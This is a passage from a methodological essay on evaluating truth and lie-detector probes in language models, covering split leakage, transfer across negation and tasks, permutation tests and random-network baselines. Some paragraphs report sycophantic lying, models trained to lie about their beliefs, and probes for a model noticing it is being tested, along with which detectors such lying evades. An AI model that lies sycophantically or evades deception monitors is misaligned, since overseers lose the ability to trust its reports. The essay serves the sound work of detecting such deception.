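Many datasets include a true and a false version of each sentence, so that a city's name alone doesn't predict the label. Splitting such a dataset at random can push a probe's accuracy below chance. For example, suppose a dataset has two statements about each of 1,000 cities, and 80% of the 2,000 statements are in the training set. A probe might learn nothing about truth and only remember which label it saw with each city. For about 80% of the test statements, the other version was in training with the opposite label, so the probe gets them wrong. For the remaining 20%, both versions are in the test set, so the probe guesses and gets half of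 them right. Its overall accuracy is about 10%.

Larger groups weaken the effect but do not remove it. If a researcher has ten statements about India, five of them true, and holds out two at random, most of the remaining eight are true only when both held-out statements are false. A probe that predicts the majority label would be right about 28% of the time on average, if it guessed whenever the eight were evenly divided. Real probes memorise less neatly, but the effect still lowers their accuracy and can hide a weak signal.

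*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes the brain-imaging version. An experimenter runs conditions A and B in four scanning runs, with A first in two of them and B first in the other two. If the measurement depends only on order, with 10 for whatever comes first and 20 for whatever comes second, the values for A are 10, 10, 20 and 20, and those for B are 20, 20, 10 and 10. An ordinary comparison of averages correctly finds no difference. Holding out the first run leaves A values that average 16.7 and B values that average 13.3. The held-out A is 10, which is nearer to B's average, and the held-out B is 20, which is nearer to A's, so a classifier that chooses the nearer average gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so accuracy is 0%.

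In leave-one-out cross-validation, even the proportion of true statements in the training set can leak the held-out label. With 50 true and 50 false statements, leaving out a true one leaves a training set that is 49.5% true, while leaving out a false one leaves it 50.5% true. A rule that ignores a statement's content and scores it by this percentage ranks every false statement above every true one, for an AUROC of 0. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) points out that reversing the sign of the rule gives a perfect AUROC of 1 on random data.

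These effects disappear if the researcher keeps balanced sets together, which means putting both versions of a sentence on the same side of the split and, for Görgen's experimenter, holding out one run of each order at a time.

### Six ways to split

Leaks aside, the choice of split determines what a good score is evidence for. Researchers can make the test statements differ from the training statements in progressively more ways:

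| Split | What training and test still share | What a high score makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Entities, topic, sentence form, prompt | The probe only fitted noise in the training statements |
| New entities | Topic, sentence form, prompt | It memorised particular cities or countries |
| New topic | Usually sentence form and prompt | It relies on the vocabulary of one subject |
| New grammatical form | Often the facts themselves | It relies on a feature that "not" reverses |
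| New dataset or task | Sometimes little beyond the language | It relies on how someone built one dataset |
| New context | Possibly the very same statements | It depends on one particular prompt |

Passing the test in one row does not imply passing the tests in the rows above it. Marks and Tegmark's transfer scores, which *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reproduces, show this. They trained a mass-mean probe on comparisons of numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish translations. Accuracy was 97% for both the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, while a classifier trained only on the wording got 49%. But a probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones was right 7% of the time for the 13B model and 55% for the 70B model. A probe that detected whether the first number was larger would score zero on this test, because a larger first number makes a "larger than" statement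 true and a "smaller than" statement false.

### New topics and negated sentences

Almost all truth probes do well on random splits. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC above 0.95 within each of their datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. Results are also mostly good on topic splits, such as Azaria and Mitchell's test on a left-out topic. These splits usually test new entities as well, since sentences about chemical elements rarely mention cities. Ying and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer between five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one worked well on the other four. However, they chose the layer and the type of probe by performance across these same five sets, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

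Negation was the first serious setback for truth probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on negated versions of the sentences. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues report in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) that accuracy fell by roughly 20%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation with two directions in place of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Their account amounts to writing an activation as

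a ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is an average activation, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds the direction 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated sentences, the true ones differ from the false ones by 2(t_G − t_P). Along the probe's direction, this gap is

4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

So the probe transfers to negated sentences if t_G is the longer vector, does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and ranks false negated sentences above true ones if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels t_P and leaves t_G. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that training on statements together with their negations helps.

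All three outcomes may occur in a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of that form. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they ranked true and false sentences almost entirely in reverse. They transferred well only in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and t_G dominated later. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a temporary stage of the computation. Researchers who probed different layers could therefore have reached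 different conclusions about negation that were each correct for the layer they studied.

The result also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* repeated the test of transfer from affirmative to negated sentences on six topics, using Llama models from 7B to 70B. According to Adarsh and colleagues' summary, consistent truth directions emerge in the more capable models.

### New tasks

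Probes transfer much less reliably when judging a statement takes more than recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. At layer 25, probes trained on single facts handled negations and conjunctions but not this kind of counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities got an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five got 0.82, so the information was there but along a different direction. Similarly, a probe trained on arithmetic equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. But the longer tasks also had longer sentences, and the researchers could not rule out that length contributed.

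Azizian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from seven question-answering tasks, including trivia, biology and mathematics. Their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, which is not quite the same as whether a statement it reads is true. On Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among the general trivia sets but mostly failed elsewhere, and training on six tasks did not produce a good probe for the seventh. Azizian and colleagues describe the probe directions as near-orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks.

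That description is too strong for the threshold. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A low cosine can also mislead, because probes that point in very different directions can still score statements almost identically. Suppose the first entry of the activations has variance 100 and the second has variance 0.01. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, yet their scores are almost the same because the second entry barely varies.

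Ying and colleagues correct for this by using the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

In the example, this gives 0.995. Across their pairs of datasets, the corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The high figure is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The result is still a good reason not to infer from a low ordinary cosine that two tasks have separate truth directions. The transfer failures themselves are better evidence for Azizian and colleagues' case.

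Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probes' AUROC on these lies was about 0.55. Chat training seems partly responsible, because probes trained on four of the kinds reached 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70B model but 0.62 in the chat version.

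When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, including the sycophantic lies, it did well on every domain. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. The result does show that one direction can separate true from false in all of these domains, but that direction need not reflect anything they have in common. Suppose truth changes only the first entry of an activation for plain facts, and only the second for sycophantic answers. The direction (1, 1) classifies both perfectly, though the two domains share nothing. In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, training on all seven tasks did about as well as adding up seven separately trained probes, as one would expect if the directions were largely separate. A joint probe may be more useful for monitoring a model, but only success on a domain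 left out of training is evidence of a shared feature.

### New prompts and contexts

A probe can also score the same statement differently when the surrounding text changes. Some of this change is appropriate, because the text can contain evidence about whether the statement is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three probing methods on four models and found that context shifted the scores in sensible ways, but that context irrelevant to a statement's truth also had a sizeable effect.

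Adarsh and colleagues compared the direction from false to true with and without an added passage, in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were almost at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle ones, but they never coincided. The study measured angles rather than transfer, and the example with (1, 5) and (1, −5) shows that angles can be a poor guide to transfer.

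Poulis and colleagues tested whether probes trained on bare statements transfer to the same statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the AUROC dropped sharply at some layers, and for counting tasks the gap was large throughout. Different wordings of the question produced closely aligned directions. Asking the question also improved transfer between tasks. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to factual statements when there was no question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on them when there was one.

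More test statements do not make up for using only one pair of prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested, built in the same way as mass-mean truth probes. Two directions from the same pair of prompts, computed on separate halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Noël also estimated how reliably the probes' scores would rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited items and a single pair of prompts, but to 0.541 with unlimited prompts.

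Prompts can introduce the same kind of confound as the EEG blocks. If the honest answers in a lie-detection dataset were produced under one instruction and the false answers under another, a probe can succeed by recognising the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, whose authors include Bürger, tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers that three models gave in character, for instance as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt.

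*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found a similar gap between instructed and trained-in lying. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, four kinds of lie detector worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lie. On 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the model's written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

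### What transfer leaves open

When transfer fails, the model's activations on the new statements may not encode truth, or they may encode it along a direction that the old probe misses. Retraining on the new statements helps to tell these apart. In the counting task, a retrained probe reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations did encode the information and the old probe missed it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found cases of the first kind. They altered statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation, and trained new probes on each altered set. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but the new probes' AUROC fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. It also fell for multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

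When transfer succeeds without leaks, the simplest explanation is that the activations contain a feature that separates true from false statements in both datasets. Marks and Tegmark's 97% accuracy when transferring from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is good evidence of such a feature. The feature might be truth, or it might be common belief. Adding more datasets of uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish the two, so a single set of popular misconceptions would be more informative.

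## What a permutation test rules out

A probe that has learned nothing about truth will sometimes score 55% or 60% on held-out statements by luck. A permutation test estimates how often that would happen. The researcher randomly shuffles the labels so that they no longer correspond to the activations, reruns the analysis, and repeats this many times with a new shuffle each time, then counts how many scores are at least as high as the real one.

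### Shuffling the labels

Take 1,000 statements, half of them true, and a probe that scores 54% in cross-validation. The test goes as follows:

1. Leave the activations alone and deal out the 1,000 labels again at random, so that the activation for "The city of Paris is in France" may now have the label "false".
2. Repeat the whole analysis with the shuffled labels, from training the probe to scoring it.
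3. Do this B times, for example 999, and record each score.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

If six of the 999 shuffled scores reach 54%, p is 7/1,000, or 0.007. We add one to both counts because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings. This means that with 999 shuffles, p can't go below 0.001, however good the probe is.

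The null hypothesis is that activations and labels are statistically independent, so knowing a statement's activation doesn't help predict its label. The test also assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every reassignment was as likely as the actual labelling. If both hold, the real score is one of B + 1 draws from the same distribution, and it lands in the top 5% only 5% of the time. This reasoning works for any kind of probe and any distribution of activations. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, note that computational biologists already used the test extensively.

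The researcher has to repeat every step that uses the labels after each shuffle. For example, the better of the two readings of a contrast-consistent search probe scores slightly above 50% on average even if its answers are random. If the researcher also picks the better reading after every shuffle, the shuffled scores rise by the same amount and the advantage cancels out.

Cross-validation complicates the permutation test because it uses each statement for both training and testing. *MVPA permutation schemes* distinguishes between relabelling the whole dataset before cross-validation and relabelling each fold separately. Relabelling the whole dataset preserves more of its structure, since each statement keeps the same shuffled label in every fold. If the probe is already trained and the test set is separate, the researcher can shuffle only the test labels, which takes less computation.

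### Statements that come in groups

Labels are often not exchangeable. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) lists paired tests, repeated measurements and studies of relatives as common cases where shuffling labels freely creates data that could never have occurred. Brain images taken seconds apart resemble each other, so the method in *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* shuffles task labels only within a scanning run.

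Truth datasets can have the same problem. Suppose a dataset contains 100 claims, half of them true, each worded in ten ways, and the researcher splits the 1,000 sentences at random. A probe that memorises each claim's label will score close to 100%, because the training set contains other wordings of the claims it is tested on. Free shuffling gives different labels to different wordings of the same claim, so memorising no longer helps and the shuffled scores drop to about 50%. The researcher then gets the smallest possible p-value, even though the probe may have learned nothing about truth in general.

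Shuffling labels between claims, so that all ten wordings of a claim get the same label, fixes this. The probe can then memorise the shuffled labels as easily as the real ones, and its original score no longer stands out from the shuffled scores. In the EEG experiment with forty categories in forty blocks, this kind of shuffling would only rename the blocks. Accuracy would be the same in every shuffle and p would be 1, which is the right result because the design cannot separate category from time.

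Datasets with a true and a false version of each sentence need a different restriction. For each pair, the researcher randomly either swaps the two labels or leaves them as they are, with equal probability. Take the earlier probe that learned only which label appeared with each city, and so scores about 10% under a random split. Suppose a weak truth signal raises this to 30%. If labels are shuffled freely, the two versions of a sentence no longer always have opposite labels, so the shuffled scores centre on 50% and the test misses the signal. If labels are swapped only within pairs, the shuffled scores centre on 10%, and 30% is clearly higher.

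Pairs can also make a result look more certain than it is, even if both versions stay on the same side of the split. A probe that compares the two versions consistently tends to get both right or both wrong, so 500 pairs amount to only 500 independent trials. If a researcher treats them as 1,000, a useless probe of this kind will pass a 5% test about 11% of the time. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives a worse case, in which two groups have ten observations each, observations within a group correlate at 0.30, and an ordinary test produces false positives 37% of the time.

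Restricting the shuffles can reduce statistical power, as Winkler and colleagues point out. One brain-imaging dataset in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) has five runs per participant. Swapping the two labels within runs gives 2⁵ = 32 labellings, but reversing every label at once leaves accuracy unchanged, so only 16 are distinct. The smallest possible p-value for one participant is therefore 1/16, or 0.0625, so no single participant's result could be significant at the 5% level. A dataset with 500 pairs has 2⁵⁰⁰ allowed labellings, so the restriction is not a problem there.

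### Testing many layers at once

A researcher who tries probes at many layers needs a test that accounts for the search. In the maximum-statistic version, the researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe at every layer on the same shuffled labels, and keeps only the highest score. After B shuffles, the researcher compares each layer's real score with the B maxima. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* used this procedure for a brain-scan classifier that had ten settings for how many features to keep. In each of 10,000 shuffles, the researchers reran all ten settings and recorded the best accuracy.

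On 100 test statements, a single probe chosen in advance needs 59% accuracy to be significant at the 5% level, while the best of the 200 candidate probes discussed earlier needs 68% if the probes are independent. Scores from real layers are correlated, so their threshold is somewhere in between. The researcher doesn't need to know how strong the correlation is, because the permutation test accounts for it: scores at neighbouring layers also rise and fall together in the shuffled data.

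Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied the same idea to about 32,000 features of a small Qwen model in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many candidate features. The researchers compared the model's answers to introspective questions with its answers to practical requests such as recipes, and in each of 200 shuffles they recorded the largest difference for any feature. But they shuffled the answers individually, even though the model had written 100 answers to each of only 40 prompts. Keeping each prompt's answers together would have been a stricter test. This matters little here, because their main evidence comes from changing the features and observing the model's output.

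### A significant score from one word

Even a correctly designed permutation test can reject the null hypothesis for a reason unrelated to truth. Suppose a certain word appears in 70% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones, and a probe classifies a statement as true if it contains that word and false if it doesn't. The probe classifies 70% of the true statements and 70% of the false ones correctly, so its accuracy is 70%.

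On 1,000 test statements, 70% accuracy is more than 12 standard deviations above chance. None of the shuffled scores will come close, so p will be 1/(B + 1), the smallest value the test can give with B shuffles. Adding more shuffles makes p smaller.

The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that activations and labels are unrelated. They are related, because the activations record the word and the word goes with the label. But this doesn't show that the probe has decoded truth. Shuffling spreads the word evenly over both labels, so it destroys the word's connection with the labels along with any connection that truth itself may have. A high score on the real labels therefore doesn't show which connection produced it.

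If the researcher already suspects the word, they can control for it with a restricted shuffle. They shuffle the labels separately among statements with the word and statements without it, which keeps the 70/30 imbalance. A probe that only detects the word then scores about 70% on both the real and the shuffled labels. If another probe scores 80% on the real labels and its shuffled scores stay near 70%, the activations contain information about the label beyond the word. But this works only for features the researcher has thought of and recorded, and a dataset may have many others.

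*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence. The paper describes the general error as a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed, such as treating a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it. Comparing a probe with one trained on a randomised network tests for this error directly, while shuffling labels does not.

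### How sample size changes the threshold

For a probe trained on separate data and tested on independent statements, half of them true, the number of correct answers under the null hypothesis is roughly binomial. The table shows the lowest score that is significant at 5% in a one-sided test. The last column converts this score into the share of statements a probe would have to recognise if it guessed at the rest.

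| Test statements | Correct answers needed | Accuracy | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 65.0% | 30% |
| 100 | 59 | 59.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 50.8% | 1.7% |
| 31,960 | 16,128 | 50.5% | 0.9% |

Neuroscientists mostly worried about the top of this table. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, trained classifiers on random numbers and found accuracies of 70% or higher in small samples. Changing the number of cross-validation folds, or repeating the procedure 20 times, made almost no difference. They saw similar scores when they decoded brain recordings made before each trial's stimulus, when there was nothing to decode. Their look-up table lists 62.5% for 40 cases, but a classifier has to exceed that score, so it needs at least 65%, the next possible score.

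Cross-validation makes binomial thresholds too lenient because the folds share training data, so their scores are not independent. In simulations from *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, binomial tests and t-tests gave far more than 5% false positives on pure noise. Combrisson and Jerbi found only small differences between binomial and permutation thresholds in their simulations, with the permutation thresholds slightly stricter for small samples.

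Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, collected the sample sizes of 642 brain-imaging studies and found a median of 89. With 100 samples, the binomial formula gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, but on real brain data it was at least 10. Varoquaux also took recordings of one person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that true accuracy should have been 50%. Almost 50 standard analysis pipelines scored between 44% and 52% when using all twelve sessions, but some reached 71% when using only four.

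Small studies also exaggerate real effects if journals publish mainly significant results. With 40 cases, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would pass the test about a third of the time, and its reported accuracy would then be at least 65%. This may partly explain Varoquaux's finding that published accuracies tend to fall as samples grow, although larger studies also include more varied participants.

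Truth-probe researchers can easily have the opposite problem, because even tiny effects are significant in a large enough dataset. The last row of the table uses the size of Marks and Tegmark's largest dataset, where an accuracy of 50.5% would be significant if every statement were an independent test case. If a word appears in 51% of true statements and 49% of false ones, a classifier using only that word would be 51% accurate, which would usually be significant with 10,000 statements. The size of the effect therefore matters much more than its significance. A researcher should report the accuracy with its margin of error, about one point either way for 10,000 independent statements, and compare it with what a classifier could achieve from the wording alone.

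A probe with a true accuracy of 52% would pass the permutation test on 10,000 statements about 99% of the time. A probe that fails has therefore very probably extracted almost nothing about the label, though a different probe might do better.

### Shuffling activations within a class

Ojala and Garriga also proposed a test with a different null hypothesis, that the entries of the activations are independent of each other once the class is known. The test leaves the labels in place and shuffles each entry separately among the true statements, then among the false ones. A true statement might end up with its first entry from a sentence about Paris and its second from a sentence about helium. Each entry keeps its average and spread within each class, but the entries no longer vary together. A probe that scores significantly better on the real data than on the shuffled data must be using the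 way the entries vary together.

In the earlier example with two entries, the true statements were at (3, 2) and (−1, −2) and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The direction (1, −1) separated them perfectly because subtracting the second entry cancelled out the topic. After shuffling within classes, a true statement is equally likely to be at (3, 2), (3, −2), (−1, 2) or (−1, −2), and the false ones are spread in the same way. The second entry no longer helps, so no straight boundary gets more than 75% right on average. The drop from 100% to 75% shows that the probe relied on the two entries together. The mass-mean direction depends only on the class averages, so this shuffling doesn't change it.

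This test helps explain how a probe works, but it can't show whether the probe relies on truth or on the misleading word, since either may be spread over many correlated entries. The result also needs careful interpretation when an activation has thousands of entries. If the entries share noise, shuffling each one separately lets that noise average out, and a probe can score higher on the shuffled activations than on the real ones.

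### From a few models to "language models"

Papers often test a probe on three or four models and draw a conclusion about language models in general. Brain researchers take a similar step when they calculate one accuracy per participant and use a t-test to check whether the average is above 50%. Allefeld and colleagues argue that a significant result shows only that some people have the effect, although researchers usually take it to mean that the effect is typical.

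The argument depends on there being no negative information. A participant's measured accuracy can fall below 50% by luck, but their true accuracy, the average over endless repetitions of the experiment, can't. The population average can therefore equal 50% only if everyone's true accuracy is exactly 50%. This makes the null hypothesis that no one's brain activity carries the information, and rejecting it means only that someone's does. If one person in five had a true accuracy of 70% and the rest were at chance, the average would be 54%, which would be significant in a large enough study.

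Transfer scores are an exception, as Allefeld and colleagues note for decoders trained on one pair of conditions and tested on another. A truth probe trained on plain statements can rank negated ones almost perfectly in reverse, so underlying transfer scores can fall above or below chance and cancel out when averaged.

Allefeld and colleagues recommend estimating prevalence, the share of the population that has the effect. Their method uses the lowest accuracy in the sample, since a high minimum means that every participant did well. Its limit is easy to derive. If a share γ of models carry the information, the chance that N randomly drawn models all do is γᴺ. Even if the probe works flawlessly on every model tested, a researcher can only rule out values of γ for which γᴺ is at most 0.05. The highest share they can rule out is

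γ₀ = 0.05^(1/N).

This limit is 37% for three models, 55% for five and 91% for 31. Success on three models therefore supports the claim that more than 37% of models carry the information, and establishing a majority takes at least five models. Allefeld and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 12 people looking at objects, for which the formula gives 78%. Their finite number of shuffles lowered the limit to 70%, and they reached it in about half of the locations where they found any information about the object's category.

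Even these percentages assume that the researcher drew the models at random from some population, which nobody does. Three sizes of Llama have the same developer and much the same design and training data, so they resemble littermates, which Lazic gives as an example of animals that do not count as independent. Retraining the probe with five random seeds doesn't help, because all five probes measure the same model. Five language models trained from different seeds would be separate draws, but only from the population of models with the same design and training data.

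Testing each model on more statements can't make up for having few models. In Lazic's illustration, a researcher takes ten measurements from each of two rats to estimate the average for all rats, which is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which is narrow but excludes the true average. Treating the two rats as the sample gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. A paper on three models can avoid the problem by naming the models and reporting a score for each, and someone who wants to monitor one model only needs to test that one.

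## Baselines stronger than chance

A permutation test sets an easy standard, since a probe that relies on a single word can pass it.

Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, showed that beating chance can be weak evidence about what the brain represents. They used fMRI recordings of people reading 384 sentences, together with seven computer models that each turn a sentence into a vector. The models had been built for very different tasks, including machine translation, matching captions to images and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gauthier and Ivanova trained decoders to predict each model's vectors from brain activity, then ranked all 384 sentences by how close their vectors were to the prediction. Guessing would put the right sentence at rank 192 on average. The decoders for six of the seven models did better than that, with the best at about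 100, and the top four did not differ significantly. These results don't show that readers translate sentences or match them to images, because the models' vectors share information, so brain activity that predicts one will tend to predict the others.

A probe's score is more informative when compared with a baseline that lacks only the property being tested. Researchers have proposed three such baselines for language models: labels that a probe can only memorise, networks with random weights, and classifiers that see only the text.

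### Labels that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a powerful probe does by itself, the worry behind "decoding from the retina". Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. The control task works as follows:

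1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping each tag about as common as it really is.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. "Run" might become a preposition everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this score from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

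On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe memorises words so well that its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence of grammar in the activations. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably increase selectivity.

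In a control task, a word keeps the same random label everywhere, so a probe that memorises the training words also does well on the test sentences. The task therefore estimates how high a probe can score by memorisation, whereas an ordinary permutation test, which doesn't fix labels this way, estimates how high it can score by luck. Shuffling truth labels between whole claims uses the same idea as the control task.

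As a control task for truth probes, a researcher could give each city a random label and apply it to every sentence about that city. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" might then both count as true. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which has about a million parameters, would be an obvious candidate. But Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words that appeared in training. If no city appears in both the training and the test set, control accuracy should be about 50% for any probe, however large. Such a grouped split already stops a probe from scoring well by memorising each city's label, so the control task is most useful when the split is random.

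Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to choosing probes by selectivity. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They recommend the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates the information in the activations. As in Ivanova and colleagues' scheme, the most accurate probe suits a researcher asking whether the activations contain the information at all, but not one asking whether the next layer could read it directly.

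Selectivity also depends on the activations, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the same methods were used on a randomly initialised model. Hewitt and Liang's results also imply this dependence, since their linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second, and 75.7% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. On the real tags, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy with the untrained network, almost as high as with the trained layers.

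### Networks with random weights

If a probe can reach 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network, a probe on the trained network has to beat that score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the salmon that Bennett and colleagues scanned, turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher resets the network's weights to random values, records its activations for the same sentences, and trains and scores a new probe. Repeating this many times gives a p-value by the same formula as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

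The paper tried the test on three tasks. For sentiment, it averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes on trained BERT all beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the 100 random networks, although the gap grew in later layers. The random networks may have done well because words like "awful" and "wonderful" reveal much of a review's sentiment, and a random network's activations still depend on the words.

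Part-of-speech probes on 500 sentences did somewhat better. Their accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, the only layers where they beat the random networks. Their margin over the random networks was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag.

In the geography experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160m's representations of their names. This time the random networks kept the trained model's word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning they explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That difference can still be modest in R², because the random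 networks' scores may hardly vary. A good part of the information the probe finds is already in the word vectors.

The experiments randomised different things, and the choice determines what a win over the baseline means:

| What the researcher changes | What survives | What a higher score for the trained model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the identity of the words | Training made the label easier to extract |
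| All layers above the word vectors | Also the learned word vectors | The layers add something to the word vectors |
| One block of layers | Everything the model computes before that block | That block contributes |
| Training time, by using an earlier checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | The label became easier to extract later in training |
| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons |

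A random rotation of the activations is not a useful baseline for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's direction can be rotated to match, which gives the same score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that a layer lacks information because a probe does no better on it than on a random layer. Much part-of-speech information is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so a trained layer may contain plenty of it and still give no higher accuracy than its random counterpart. Similarly, the sentiment result shows that this probe's accuracy is no evidence that training put sentiment information in BERT, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

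The paper suggests that a label that can't be decoded linearly from the words would be a useful contrast. Truth is a good candidate, since neither "lion" nor "mammal" makes a sentence true by itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* compared Llama-3.1-8B with trained and random weights on statements about which class an animal belongs to. With trained weights, all four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements. With random weights, logistic regression and a support vector machine scored 0.50, a small neural network 0.52 and a mass-mean probe 0.58.

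This is strong evidence that the probes depend on something the model learned. The researchers reported one score per probe instead of a distribution over many random networks, but the gap is so large that testing more networks probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Keeping the trained word vectors would have been a stricter test, because the learned vectors for "lion" and "mammal" may already have something in common.

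### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Random layers can also scramble the words and make them harder to extract, which makes the baseline too easy. *How High Is 0.6?* avoids this by comparing the probe with the text itself. The researcher first declares a set of simple inputs, O, such as the wording of a statement. I stands for the full input to the model and T for the label. For a numerical label,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

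which is the share of the variation in T that the best possible predictor could explain from O alone. The ceiling is the same quantity with I in place of O, and the headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. A probe's normalised score is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 0 when the probe does no better than the simple inputs and 1 when it recovers everything the full input could add.

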